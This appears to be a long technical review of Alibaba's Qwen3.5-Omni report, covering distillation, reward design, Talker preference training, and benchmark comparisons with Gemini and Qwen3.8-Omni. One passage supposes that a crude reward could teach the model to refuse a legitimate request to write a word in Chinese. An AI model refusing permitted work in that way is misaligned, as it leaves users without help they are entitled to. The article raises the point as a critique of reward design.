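The team calls this method on-policy distillation. A policy is a model's way of choosing its next token, and on-policy distillation normally means that the student writes the text and a teacher scores it. The *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* describes this usual method, in which the student answered a set of prompts and training moved its probabilities towards those of a larger teacher.

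Cao and colleagues use the same approach for speech. The student hears the question and writes an answer. The teacher reads the typed question and calculates how probable it finds each of the student's tokens. The score for token t is

Aₜ = log π_teacher(yₜ | typed question, y₁…yₜ₋₁) − log π_student(yₜ | spoken question, y₁…yₜ₋₁)

Here yₜ is the token the student generated, y₁…yₜ₋₁ are the tokens before it, and π is the probability each model gives yₜ. Suppose the student has generated "It could be either, so you should" and continues with "take", which it gave a probability of 0.6. If the teacher gives "take" only 0.1, the score is log(0.1/0.6) = −1.8, and training makes "take" less likely at that point. If the student had instead continued with "measure", which the student gave 0.1 and the teacher 0.5, the score would be +1.6.

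This method trains the student to recover when it starts an answer badly. In the procedure the Qwen team describes, however, the student is trained only on continuations of good answers. If it starts badly in a real conversation, it has to continue from text that was not in this training, a problem known as exposure bias.

"Self-distillation from text to speech" would be a more accurate name for Qwen's procedure than "on-policy", unless the short description leaves out a step. "On-policy" fits in part, because the targets apparently come from the model itself and so are worded much as it would write anyway. But the model produces them in response to typed questions, and the team mentions neither answers written after hearing the question nor a teacher that scores them.

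The difference can affect the results. Cao and colleagues trained versions of Qwen3-Omni on about 28,000 questions in both forms. Before this training, its scores on spoken questions averaged 11.3% below those of the text-only model. Their on-policy method cut the shortfall to 3.4%, while fine-tuning on finished answers from the text-only model increased it to 19.6%. However, those answers may have suited the student less well than its own would have, because a different model wrote them. Another method that the researchers also describe as on-policy left a shortfall of 20.2%, so having the student write the text doesn't guarantee a smaller shortfall.

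*CORD* (2026) describes an experiment closer to Qwen's stage, because one model is both teacher and student. The model answers a spoken question, then scores its own answer while reading the typed version of the question. Most tokens had nearly the same probability whether the question was spoken or typed. The large differences were mainly on a few decisive words, such as "therefore" or the letter of the chosen option, and often came early in the answer.

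Across three tests, this method cut the average gap from 15.3 points to 8.9 in one model and from 10.9 to 6.0 in another. More conventional distillation cut it only to 10.9 and 9.7. The method also rewards the model for reaching the same final answer in both forms, which may account for part of its lead. On this evidence, Qwen's second stage probably narrowed the gap, but scoring the model's own answers to spoken questions might have narrowed it further. iFlytek reports in the *Spark-Audio 1.0 Technical Report* (2026) that its model, trained with such scores from a text-only teacher, beats Qwen3.5-Omni-Flash in spoken dialogue, though the two models also differ in encoders and data.

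Training on many answers to typed questions could teach the model to ignore how people speak. If the bicycle's owner asks the question in a shaking voice after a fall, the typed version contains no sign of fear, so the target answer can't respond to it. In Cao and colleagues' experiment, fine-tuning on the text-only model's answers reduced accuracy on MMAR, a test of reasoning about speech, music and other sounds, from 71.3% to 59.9%. Their own method reduced it only to 69.3%. The Qwen team doesn't say how it guarded against this loss.

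A model can also answer less accurately when it responds in speech. *Reducing the Output-Mode Gap in Speech Language Models via Joint-Output On-Policy Distillation* (2026) examines this problem in models that generate text and sound in one sequence. A further advantage of Qwen3.5-Omni's split between Thinker and Talker is that the Thinker generates only text, so turning on speech should not by itself change the answer.

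### Rewarding long conversations

The third stage uses RL on conversations with many turns. The team had noticed that the model sometimes switched language without being asked, changed its persona, or gradually stopped following earlier instructions. For example, a user might ask the model to act as a patient bicycle teacher and give short answers in English. Fifteen turns later, the model might insert a Chinese phrase, become curt, or give a long lecture.

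Each fault can appear in a message that looks fine by itself, so the reward has to account for the earlier conversation. A simple program can detect a Chinese phrase or count words. Checking whether the teacher still sounds patient is harder and probably requires another model as a judge. Qwen3-Omni's training used both types of reward. Rules checked tasks such as mathematics and coding, while Qwen3 and Qwen2.5-VL graded answers that had no simple check, using a reference answer where possible.

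The Qwen3.5-Omni team says only that it designed rewards around these faults. The exact definitions matter because a model can satisfy a crude rule in unhelpful ways. If the rule penalises every Chinese character in an English conversation, the model may learn to refuse when the user asks how to write "bicycle" in Chinese. The team also doesn't name the RL algorithm, say how long the conversations were, or report how often the faults occurred before and after this training. Omni-Plus follows written instructions slightly better than its text-only counterpart. The team attributes this to the second and third stages but doesn't test either stage separately.

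### Teaching the Talker to speak

The Talker's training has four stages. In the first, the team used more than 20 million hours of multilingual speech, or about 900 billion codec frames at 12.5 frames a second. They paired the speech with context from other media so that the Talker could learn how a situation affects the way people speak. The tasks also included following instructions about how to speak, such as reading a sentence in a whisper.

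In a collection this large, many transcripts don't match their recordings. If the speaker says "the chain is, um, stiff, you see" and the transcript reads "The chain is stiff", the Talker learns to add words that aren't in the text. In the second stage, the team therefore sorted the data by quality and continued training on the higher-quality portion. It reports that this reduced invented speech and made the voice more natural.

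The team used Qwen3-Omni-Captioner, a version of Qwen3-Omni that writes detailed descriptions of any sound, but doesn't explain what for. The descriptions could have helped to find recordings with background music or several speakers, or served as instructions, such as "a tired man speaks slowly". The team also doesn't give the size of the higher-quality part of the data or the criteria for choosing it.

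This stage also extended the Talker's context to 64,000 tokens, about a quarter of the Thinker's. If the Talker receives one representation for each of the Thinker's audio tokens, its context can hold nearly three hours of sound, with little room left for its own speech. The bicycle clip fits easily, but a ten-hour recording or even a 400-second 720p video doesn't. For these, the system must either shorten what it passes to the Talker or run the Talker far beyond its training length, and the team doesn't say which. The limit might also explain why one Alibaba Cloud product page lists a 64k context for the Plus version.

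### Learning from preferred readings

The third stage uses people's preferences. Suppose the Talker has to say "I'm afraid the frame is cracked" to someone who has just described a crash, and it produces one calm, slow reading and one cheerful one. A speech recogniser would give both the same score because both contain the right words, but a listener can easily choose between them.

The team collected human judgements in several languages and trained the Talker with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, designed it as a simpler alternative to training a separate reward model and then using RL. For one pair of readings, the software reduces the loss

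L = −log σ( β log [π(y₁|x) / π₀(y₁|x)] − β log [π(y₂|x) / π₀(y₂|x)] )

- x is the context, including the conversation and the sentence to be spoken.
- y₁ is the preferred reading and y₂ the rejected one.
- π is the probability that the current Talker gives to a reading, and π₀ is the probability from the reference model, normally a frozen copy from before this training.
- β controls how far the Talker may move away from the reference model. A larger value keeps it closer.
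- σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

At the start, the Talker and its frozen copy are identical, so both logarithms are 0, σ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training then makes each frame of the calm reading 5% more probable and each frame of the cheerful one 5% less probable. If both readings have 40 frames, the calm one becomes 1.05⁴⁰ ≈ 7 times as probable as before, and the cheerful one becomes 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.13 times as probable. With β = 0.1, the expression inside σ is 0.1 × (1.95 + 2.05) = 0.4, so σ rises to about 0.60 and the loss falls to 0.51.

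The software also gives more weight to pairs that the Talker still ranks wrongly. In this example, the weight falls from 0.5 to 0.4 as the Talker learns the preference. However, the formula depends only on the difference between the readings, so the loss would also fall if both became less probable, provided the cheerful one fell further.

The team doesn't say how many pairs or annotators it used, what value it chose for β, or what it asked people to judge. A tone that sounds calm in one language can sound cold in another, so it matters whether the annotators were native speakers.

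### Scoring several readings with rules

The same stage also includes rewards that a program can calculate. For these, the team used Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), which Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, developed at Alibaba for text models. The Talker produces a group of G readings of the same sentence, and training increases

J = (1/G) Σᵢ min( sᵢ Aᵢ, clip(sᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ )

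with Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r) and sᵢ = [π(yᵢ|x) / π′(yᵢ|x)]^(1/|yᵢ|)

- rᵢ is the reward for reading yᵢ, and mean(r) and std(r) are the average and standard deviation of the group's rewards.
- Aᵢ, the advantage, is positive for readings that score above the group's average and negative for those below it.
- π′ is the probability from the version of the Talker that produced the readings, and π is the probability from the current version. They differ because the software updates the model several times with one batch of readings.
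- |yᵢ| is the length of the reading in tokens. The root makes sᵢ the average change per token.
- "clip" keeps sᵢ within a narrow range around 1, whose width ε determines. Once a good reading has become more probable by that margin, the formula gives no further gain for raising it.

Suppose the Talker reads "The new chain costs 24 euros" four times. A speech recogniser's transcript matches the sentence for three readings, which each get a reward of 1, but has "42" instead of "24" for the fourth, which gets 0. The average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct reading has an advantage of 0.58 and the wrong one has −1.73. If all four were correct, their rewards would be equal and the Talker would learn nothing from the sentence.

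This reward is only an example, because the team doesn't define its rules. They may resemble the rules for Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS, which include a reward for correct words.

GSPO suits Qwen3.5-Omni because both of its main networks are mixtures of experts. An older algorithm, GRPO, calculates a ratio for each token. In a 48-layer Qwen3 model, Zheng and colleagues found that about 10% of the experts used for the same text changed after a single update. This made the token ratios vary sharply, and training could fail unless the software recorded and reused the old choice of experts. GSPO doesn't need that step because it calculates one ratio for the whole response, which varies less.

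Clipping the ratio may matter more than using it as a weight. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) compares training a Qwen3 mixture-of-experts model on mathematics with and without the ratio as a weight. Both versions kept the clipping, and their learning curves mostly overlapped.

GSPO also has a weakness with long texts, which *HISPO* (2026) describes, because it treats the whole response as one unit. If the Talker says "The new chain costs" correctly and gets only the number wrong, GSPO also lowers the probability of the correct frames. Zheng and colleagues offer a variant with a separate advantage for each token, but the Qwen team doesn't say whether it used this variant to train the Talker.

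The team reports that this stage made speech more stable and natural. It gives only the error rate after the stage, so readers can't tell how much DPO, GSPO and the earlier training each contributed to that result.

### Tuning for particular speakers

In the last stage, the team lightly tuned the Talker on the voices of particular speakers. Each example was in a single language, but the tuned Talker can generate speech in these voices in all 29 languages tested.

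The closest comparison of speech before and after tuning comes from two of the team's own tests, run on the same test sets. One uses voices imitated from a short sample, and the other uses tuned voices. The word error rate was higher with the tuned voices in 19 of the 29 languages. In Danish it was 7.2% instead of 3.6%, while in German it was 0.2% instead of 0.4%. The two tests use different voices, so the tuning may not have caused these differences, but the results give no sign that tuning makes speech more accurate in general. The team's stated aims for this stage were likeness to the speaker, naturalness, expressiveness and control, and it publishes no before-and-after scores for them.

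### Safety training and cloned voices

The main text of the technical report describes no safety training for either network. The teachers started from the base version of Qwen3.5, so the Thinker wouldn't automatically inherit any safety training that the finished Qwen3.5 received. The teachers' examples may have included refusals of harmful requests, which the second stage could then have extended from typed to spoken requests.

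The Qwen team reported that the standard version of Qwen3-Omni scored 99.3 out of 100 on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests within VoiceBench. For Qwen3.5-Omni, the team gives only the overall VoiceBench score, which combines safety with knowledge and other skills. A customer could run the AdvBench requests through the API, but the score would also reflect the effect of any filter that Alibaba applies outside the model.

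Voice cloning raises a different problem, because a caller could use a stranger's voice to ask that person's family for money. The technical report's main text describes no check that a speaker has agreed to the cloning. Such a check would normally be part of the hosted service, not the model's training. Alibaba Cloud's separate enrolment step would let the company ask for proof of consent or reject a recording. The report covers the model and not the terms of the service, so it doesn't show whether the company does so.

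## What the tests show

The Qwen team's most prominent claim about Qwen3.5-Omni is that the Plus version achieves state-of-the-art results on 215 audio and audio-visual "subtasks and benchmarks". A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Most of the 215 entries are single languages within what is probably one collection of recordings, rather than separate tests.

### What the 215 results count

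The Decoder lists how many results fall into each category, which the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* does not do. The right-hand column shows how many comparisons the April report makes or implies in each category.

| Category | Among the 215 | Comparisons in the April report |
|---|---|---|
| Audio-visual benchmarks | 3 | 8 |
| Audio benchmarks, including spoken dialogue | 5 | 9 |
| Speech-recognition benchmarks | 8 | 8 |
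| Speech translation, one language at a time | 156 | about 230 |
| Speech recognition, one language at a time | 43 | 60 |

The last two rows account for 199 of the 215 results, or 93%. Those 199 results probably all come from FLEURS, a collection of sentences that people read aloud in many languages. A model that translates Spanish well will usually do well in Portuguese and Catalan too, so the results aren't independent of one another.

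The 215 also seem to include only the wins. Plus beats Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, its main rival at the time, on exactly three of the eight audio-visual benchmarks, five of the nine audio benchmarks and all eight recognition benchmarks. Translating 59 languages to and from both English and Chinese gives about 230 combinations, so the 156 would be only some of them. If this reconstruction is right, Plus won about two thirds of roughly 315 comparisons, and "state of the art" would mean ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro, the only outside model in those tables.

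A count of wins also doesn't show how large the leads are. On average across the FLEURS languages, Plus scores 32.8 for translation and Gemini 32.1. In speech recognition, Plus gets 6.55% of words wrong and Gemini 7.32%. The large leads are mostly in Chinese. On a set of Cantonese recordings, Plus has an error rate of 1.95% and Gemini 13.40%. On KeSpeech, which covers Chinese dialects, the rates are 3.46% and 23.67%.

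None of the eight recognition benchmarks tests whether the model can tell who is speaking. *Qwen3.8-Omni*, the September 2026 report on the successor, includes tests that do, using a version of the word error rate that also counts words assigned to the wrong speaker. Plus has an error rate of 89.6% on AliMeeting, a set of Chinese meetings, and 63.9% on a set of English conversations, compared with 53.1% and 26.6% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, a newer Google model. On other meeting recordings, scored only on the words, Plus has an error rate of 4.8%. It evidently recognizes the words but often can't tell who said them, which fits Alibaba Cloud's advice to keep recordings with several speakers under a minute.

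### Did learning sound weaken other skills?

To check whether training on sound made the model worse at text and vision, the Qwen team compared Omni-Plus with Qwen3.5-Plus-Instruct, which takes in text and images but not sound. The table shows some of the scores.

| Benchmark | What it asks for | Qwen3.5-Plus-Instruct | Omni-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | answers to questions from many academic subjects | 86.8 | 85.9 |
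| GPQA | answers to graduate-level science questions | 85.9 | 83.9 |
| IFBench | text that meets precise instructions | 51.1 | 52.6 |
| AA-LCR | reasoning across long documents | 62.0 | 57.0 |
| BFCL-V4 | correct calls to software functions | 66.1 | 63.3 |
| RealWorldQA | answers about photos of everyday scenes | 79.1 | 84.1 |
| LVBench | answers about long videos | 68.6 | 71.2 |

Omni-Plus scores lower on 12 of the 14 text benchmarks, higher on one and the same on one, with an average drop of 1.4 points. If the models were equally good and each difference were a coin toss, a split this uneven would occur about once in 300 tries. The benchmarks overlap in what they measure, so chance would produce such a split more often than that. The pattern still looks like a small but real loss, although the team describes the result as "without degradation".

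The largest drop is on AA-LCR, a test with long texts, even though handling long inputs is one of the model's selling points. On LongBench v2, which also uses long texts, the drop is only 0.6 points.

On still images, Omni-Plus does worse on 15 of 24 measures and better on eight. On video, it does better on all six benchmarks, by an average of 1.8 points. The team suggests that training on pictures and sound together caused this improvement, but more training on video, even without sound, might have had the same effect.

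This comparison can't show whether the architecture is good, because both models probably have the same hybrid mixture-of-experts network, and any strength or weakness of that network would affect both scores. It also can't isolate the effect of training on sound, because Omni-Plus received about four trillion further tokens of pretraining, including text and images, and went through its own post-training. The extra text may have offset some of the harm from training on sound, or the different post-training may have caused a drop unrelated to sound.

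In a cleaner experiment, the team would train two copies of the same Qwen3.5 base model on the same text, images and silent video, add sound for only one, and give both the same post-training. The team's earlier experiment with Qwen3-Omni came closer to this, but used much smaller models.

There is no text-only comparison for Flash. It scores well below Plus, with 59.0 to Plus's 84.4 on HMMT, a mathematics competition. Flash's smaller size probably explains most of that difference.

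### Against Gemini 3.1 Pro

Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus is ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro in music and spoken dialogue but behind on most tests that combine sound with pictures, so the two are closer than the count of 215 suggests.

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| VoiceBench | answer spoken questions, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests | 88.9 | 93.1 |
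| RUL-MuchoMusic | answer questions about a piece of music | 59.6 | 72.4 |
| MMAR | reason about speech, music and other sounds | 83.7 | 80.0 |
| DailyOmni | connect sounds and pictures in everyday videos | 82.7 | 84.6 |
| WorldSense | answer questions about real-world videos with sound | 65.5 | 62.8 |
| AV-SpeakerBench | follow who says what in a video | 75.1 | 71.3 |
| VideoMME with audio | answer questions about videos of varying length | 89.0 | 83.7 |
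| Qualcomm IVD | answer a question that someone asks aloud in a video | 66.2 | 68.5 |
| Omni-Cloze | describe a video in enough detail to fill gaps in a text about it | 57.2 | 64.8 |
| OmniGAIA | combine recordings with web search and other tools | 68.9 | 57.2 |

On an eighth audio-visual test, AVUT, Gemini scores 85.6 and Plus scores 85.0. The team concludes that Plus matches Gemini in overall audio-visual understanding. But on the five tests with typed questions about videos, Plus averages 2.1 points less than Gemini.

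Plus's lead over Gemini at launch depended on the choice of tests. The team's launch chart, which The Decoder reproduces, shows five audio-visual benchmarks, on which Plus leads by an average of 1.7 points. The April report adds AV-SpeakerBench, VideoMME and OmniGAIA, the three on which Gemini has its largest leads. Over all eight, Plus trails by an average of 1.5 points.

Small differences in score mean little here. In the September retest in *Qwen3.8-Omni*, most of Plus's scores moved by a point or less. VoiceBench, for example, went from 93.1 to 92.9, and RUL-MuchoMusic from 72.4 to 71.6. But Plus's score on Qualcomm IVD, the test most like the bicycle clip, fell from 68.5 to 65.6, slightly below Gemini's 66.2 in April. One of the three audio-visual wins among the 215 is therefore doubtful. The leads in music and dialogue are too large for changes of this size to erase.

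Qwen3.5-Omni's biggest audio-visual win is on Omni-Cloze. Junyang Lin, Alibaba's chief AI developer until shortly before the launch, co-wrote the paper that benchmark comes from. A team's own benchmark tends to favor what the team has worked on, though that doesn't make the score wrong.

A high score on a video test also doesn't prove that a model used the sound. *Boosting Omni-Modal Language Models* (2026) warns that models can answer some audio-visual questions from the pictures alone. VideoMME seems to contain many such questions. The Plus model scores 81.9 in the team's vision tests, apparently without the soundtrack, and 83.7 with it. The 1.8-point gain is better evidence of combined hearing and seeing than the total score.

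Plus trails Gemini by 11.7 points on OmniGAIA, possibly because the tasks take many steps and Plus has no thinking mode in which to plan them. Gemini's reasoning may also have contributed to the gap, but the team doesn't say how much it allowed.

### Clear words and natural speech

The team judges the Talker's output mostly by word error rate. The model reads a text aloud, a speech recogniser transcribes the recording, and a program counts the differences between the transcript and the text.

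On SEED-TTS, a standard test in which the model imitates a voice from a short sample, Plus has an error rate of 0.99% in Chinese and 1.26% in English. It ranks third in Chinese and first in English among the 13 systems in the table. CosyVoice 3, another Alibaba system, has error rates of 0.71% in Chinese and 1.45% in English.

The team also writes that Plus has the lowest error rate in 22 of 29 languages when imitating a voice. Only 13 of those results come from comparisons with other systems, in a test of 20 languages that included the commercial products MiniMax and ElevenLabs. In the other nine languages, the team's table compares Plus only with recordings of people, and Plus has the lower error rate in all nine. In Hebrew, the recogniser got 7.9% of the words wrong for Plus and 16.2% for the human speakers.

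A clean, even synthetic voice is easier to transcribe than recordings of people, which contain background noise, hesitations and regional accents that can cause recognition errors. The result therefore doesn't mean that Plus speaks better Hebrew than people do.

When the model speaks in tuned, ready-made voices instead of imitating a sample, it has the lowest error rate in 10 of the 29 languages, more than any of the other four systems tested. ElevenLabs has the lowest rate in eight languages, MiniMax in five, Gemini 2.5 Pro in four and GPT-Audio in two. In Chinese, however, Plus's error rate is only 0.001 percentage points lower than MiniMax's.

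The model can also reproduce a speaker's voice in another language, such as a Chinese speaker's voice in Korean. Plus has the lowest error rate in 10 of 12 language pairs. For Chinese to Korean, the team highlights a 72% reduction in errors, from CosyVoice 3's 14.4% to Plus's 4.03%. But the previous model, Qwen3-Omni, had already reached 5.13%, and the reduction from that is 21%.

Rankings on harder texts are unstable. At launch, the team reported an error rate of 6.24% on SEED's hard set, compared with 8.62% for MiniMax, according to The Decoder. In the September tests with ready-made voices, MiniMax had the lower error rate, at 6.82% compared with 7.30% for Plus. The voices or services may have changed in between.

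Word error rate misses much of what makes speech sound natural. An unsuitable tone or an odd pause doesn't raise the rate if the words are recognisable. A recogniser can also use the rest of the sentence to transcribe a badly pronounced word correctly, so the mistake isn't counted.

Some of Alibaba's in-house tests in *Qwen3.8-Omni* measure these things directly:

| Test | Plus | Gemini 3.1 TTS Flash | Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash-Realtime |
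|---|---|---|---|
| Speech sounds pronounced correctly | 61.3% | 86.6% | 93.3% |
| Requests for a speaking style carried out | 61.5% | 97.5% | 95.0% |
| Naturalness comparisons won | 28.0% | 74.2% | 72.7% |

Gemini's speech model does far better than Plus on all three, even though its word error rate is about twice as high on SEED's Chinese set (2.41% against 1.12%) and more than twice as high on the hard set. Alibaba had a reason to make its old model look weak beside the new one, but no reason to favor Google's. The team doesn't describe the listeners or say which systems Plus was compared with for naturalness.

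Plus has another weakness that doesn't appear in tests with short sentences. When it imitates a voice in long Chinese passages, its error rate rises to 19.25%, compared with 1.74% for the successor. In long English passages, the error rate for Plus is 4.52%.

### Coding from spoken and filmed instructions

The team's most surprising claim is that Plus can write code from spoken instructions and video without being specifically trained to. The team calls this "Audio-Visual Vibe Coding" and describes it as an emergent by-product of training on more data from all media. In a launch demonstration, the model built a working snake game from a spoken description and a video clip. The main text of the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* repeats the claim but gives no test score for it.

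Snake is a poor test because it is one of the most common programming exercises. A model that recognizes the word "snake" can reproduce the game from its training data without using the video. The team had also trained the model in coding, vision and answering spoken questions, so at most the ability to combine these skills emerged without training. Even that is uncertain, because the pretraining data may have included programming tutorials in which people explain code aloud while it appears on the screen.

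To test the claim, the team could search its data for recordings paired with code, remove them, retrain the model and see whether the ability remains. It could also measure the ability in models of several sizes to see whether it appears suddenly or grows steadily along with ordinary coding skill. Only Alibaba can run these experiments, but outsiders can check whether the model uses the recording by giving it instructions that make no sense without it.

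Han, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Omni2Web*, did this with web pages. In each of 918 screen recordings, a person asks for 10 to 20 changes while pointing with the cursor, using phrases such as "move this below that". Nine of the ten authors list Alibaba as an affiliation, so this isn't an independent test. They scored the models on three tasks:

| Task | Plus | Rank of Plus | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
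| Edit the page directly | 29.56 | 9th of 15 | 51.17 |
| Turn the recording into clear written instructions | 49.14 | 1st of 17 | 49.14 |
| Have a separate coding model carry out those instructions | 51.08 | 1st of 17 | 51.08 |

Even the score of 29.56 for direct editing overstates how well Plus made the requested changes. Half of that score came from leaving the rest of the page undamaged, which is worth a fifth of the available points. Plus made only about 12% of the requested changes. It was worst at moving elements, with 1.8% done correctly, and best at rewriting text, with 25.1%.

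Plus is much better at working out what the person wants. It came first, narrowly ahead of Claude Opus 5, which scored 48.91 with a transcript and pictures but no sound. The coding model scored 89.69 when given perfect instructions, so even the best instructions written from a recording left out or garbled a lot. A developer using Plus for such work would probably do better to have it write the instructions and have another model write the code.

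Han and colleagues also varied what Plus received:

| Input | Direct editing | Written instructions | With the coding model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 23.59 | 28.65 | 31.07 |
| Transcript and silent video | 22.43 | 32.58 | 31.26 |
| Video with its original sound | 29.56 | 49.14 | 51.08 |

Adding silent video to the transcript helped very little. The large gain came with the original soundtrack, which shows when the person said each word. In another experiment, with 300 recordings, the researchers shifted the sound by five seconds without changing its content, and the instruction score fell by 13.73 points. Plus therefore seems to match the word "this" with the cursor's position when the word is spoken. This is good evidence that the model aligns sound and pictures in time, but the tests can't separate the effect of TM-RoPE from that of the written timestamps.

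None of this settles whether the ability emerged without training or whether a model needs built-in audio processing for such tasks. *Sandboxed Coding Agents are Competitive Omni-modal Task Solvers* (2026) reports that coding agents limited to text and images matched or beat leading omni models on several audio-video benchmarks. The agents wrote programs to extract transcripts and relevant frames. Such an agent would be a good baseline for the snake game.

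### Results from outside Alibaba's reports

Since August 2026, other papers have included Qwen3.5-Omni in their tests. *OmniAssistBench* (2026) examines how well a model watching a video can assist someone whose requests are added to the soundtrack as synthetic speech. Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus scores 51.6 overall, compared with 66.4 for Gemini 3 Pro and 51.2 for Qwen3-Omni, a much smaller model.

Plus scores slightly higher than Gemini on proactive responses (61.0 against 58.6) but much lower on tracking a process (56.2 against 72.2). In the section with real-world cases, it scores lower than even Qwen3-Omni (50.6 against 53.8). This test shows little benefit from Alibaba's use of a larger model and far more audio.

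An assistant should sometimes stay silent, such as when the bicycle's owner asks a friend in the workshop "what's wrong with it?" *Can Omni-modal LLMs Understand Spoken Intentions?* (Xin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests such decisions with 1,000 AI-generated videos in Chinese and English. Silence is the right response in 11.3% of them. When a reply is needed, a model gets half the credit for addressing the right request in the right language, and the other half if the help also fits the scene.

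Qwen3.5-Omni-Flash scores 34.2, compared with 56.9 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 59.6 for the best model, Gemini 3.7 Flash. When a reply has to suit several people at once, the Qwen model scores 3.7, though the best result is only 25.9. The proprietary models ran in their default thinking mode, which gives Gemini an advantage because Qwen3.5-Omni-Flash has no such mode. The result is also weak evidence about Plus, a much larger model.

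*Do Multi-Turn Conversational Capabilities Carry Over from Text to Speech?* (2026) is more favourable. It compares typed and spoken versions of the same conversations and scores Qwen3.5-Omni at 89.9. This appears to be the percentage of the cases the model passes in text that it also passes in speech. Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 scores between 57 and 85, depending on the kind of task.

If that reading is right, the gap between typing and speaking is even smaller than it appears from the score. Qwen3.5-Omni also passed some cases in speech that it failed in text, which brings the totals to about 73.7% for text and 73.0% for speech. The post-training stage aimed at this gap may have helped.

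### The comparison with Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash

Alibaba released the successor, Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash, on 18 September 2026. Alibaba reports an average gain of more than 26% over Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus in 30 evaluations, according to TechNode's *Alibaba’s Qwen releases Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash with 1M-token context* (2026) and 凤凰网's *阿里发布Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash* (2026). The technical report gives a gain of more than 25% over 29 evaluations and doesn't list which ones are included.

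These percentages are relative. An average that rises from 50 to 63 has gained 26%, but only 13 points. The gains also differ greatly by type of task, as averages calculated from the scores in *Qwen3.8-Omni* show:

| Group of benchmarks | Plus | Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio understanding (3) | 81.6 | 81.2 | −0.4% |
| Audio-visual understanding (5) | 76.0 | 78.7 | +3.5% |
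| Audio-visual reasoning (4) | 55.9 | 67.6 | +21% |
| Agent work with tools (4) | 43.3 | 62.9 | +45% |

Plus is about as good as its successor at recognising and describing audio, but much weaker at reasoning about video and carrying out long tasks. On WildClawBench-MM, which tests the use of tools with images, video and audio, Plus scores 34.5 and its successor scores 71.0.

The successor can reason at length before it answers, which probably explains part of the improvement. But much of the improvement on StreamingBench and Omni2Web doesn't depend on longer reasoning, because the successor's live version runs without it and still outscores Plus. On StreamingBench, the live version scores 78.9, the full model 80.8 and Plus 57.1. On direct editing in Omni2Web, they score 45.1, 56.7 and 29.6.

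The September report also tests reasoning about long recordings, which the audio tests in the April report don't cover. On LongAudioSpan, Plus answers 74.4% of questions correctly but scores 49.8 under a more detailed marking scheme. The successor scores 82.7 and 71.8. On one part of LAMAR-Bench, another long-audio test, Plus scores 21.6 and the successor 62.2. The team doesn't give the lengths of the recordings, so these results can't be used to check the claim that Plus can handle ten hours of audio. They suggest that fitting a long recording into the context is easier than reasoning about it.

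Several of the new benchmarks, including LongAudioSpan, LAMAR-Bench and Omni2Web, have authors from the Qwen-Omni team. The report also gives conflicting results for one of them, OmniVChat-Bench, which tests audio-visual conversation. The text describes a tie at 89.0, but the tables give Plus 52.1.

The successor does worse than Plus on some basic listening tasks. Its word error rate over 60 languages is 9.3%, compared with 7.2% for Plus, and its VoiceBench score is 91.6, compared with 92.9. One possible reason is that its general pretraining stage used 0.7 trillion audio tokens, about a third as many as Qwen3.5-Omni's. The extra audio may have helped Plus most with multilingual speech recognition, which also accounts for most of the 215 results.
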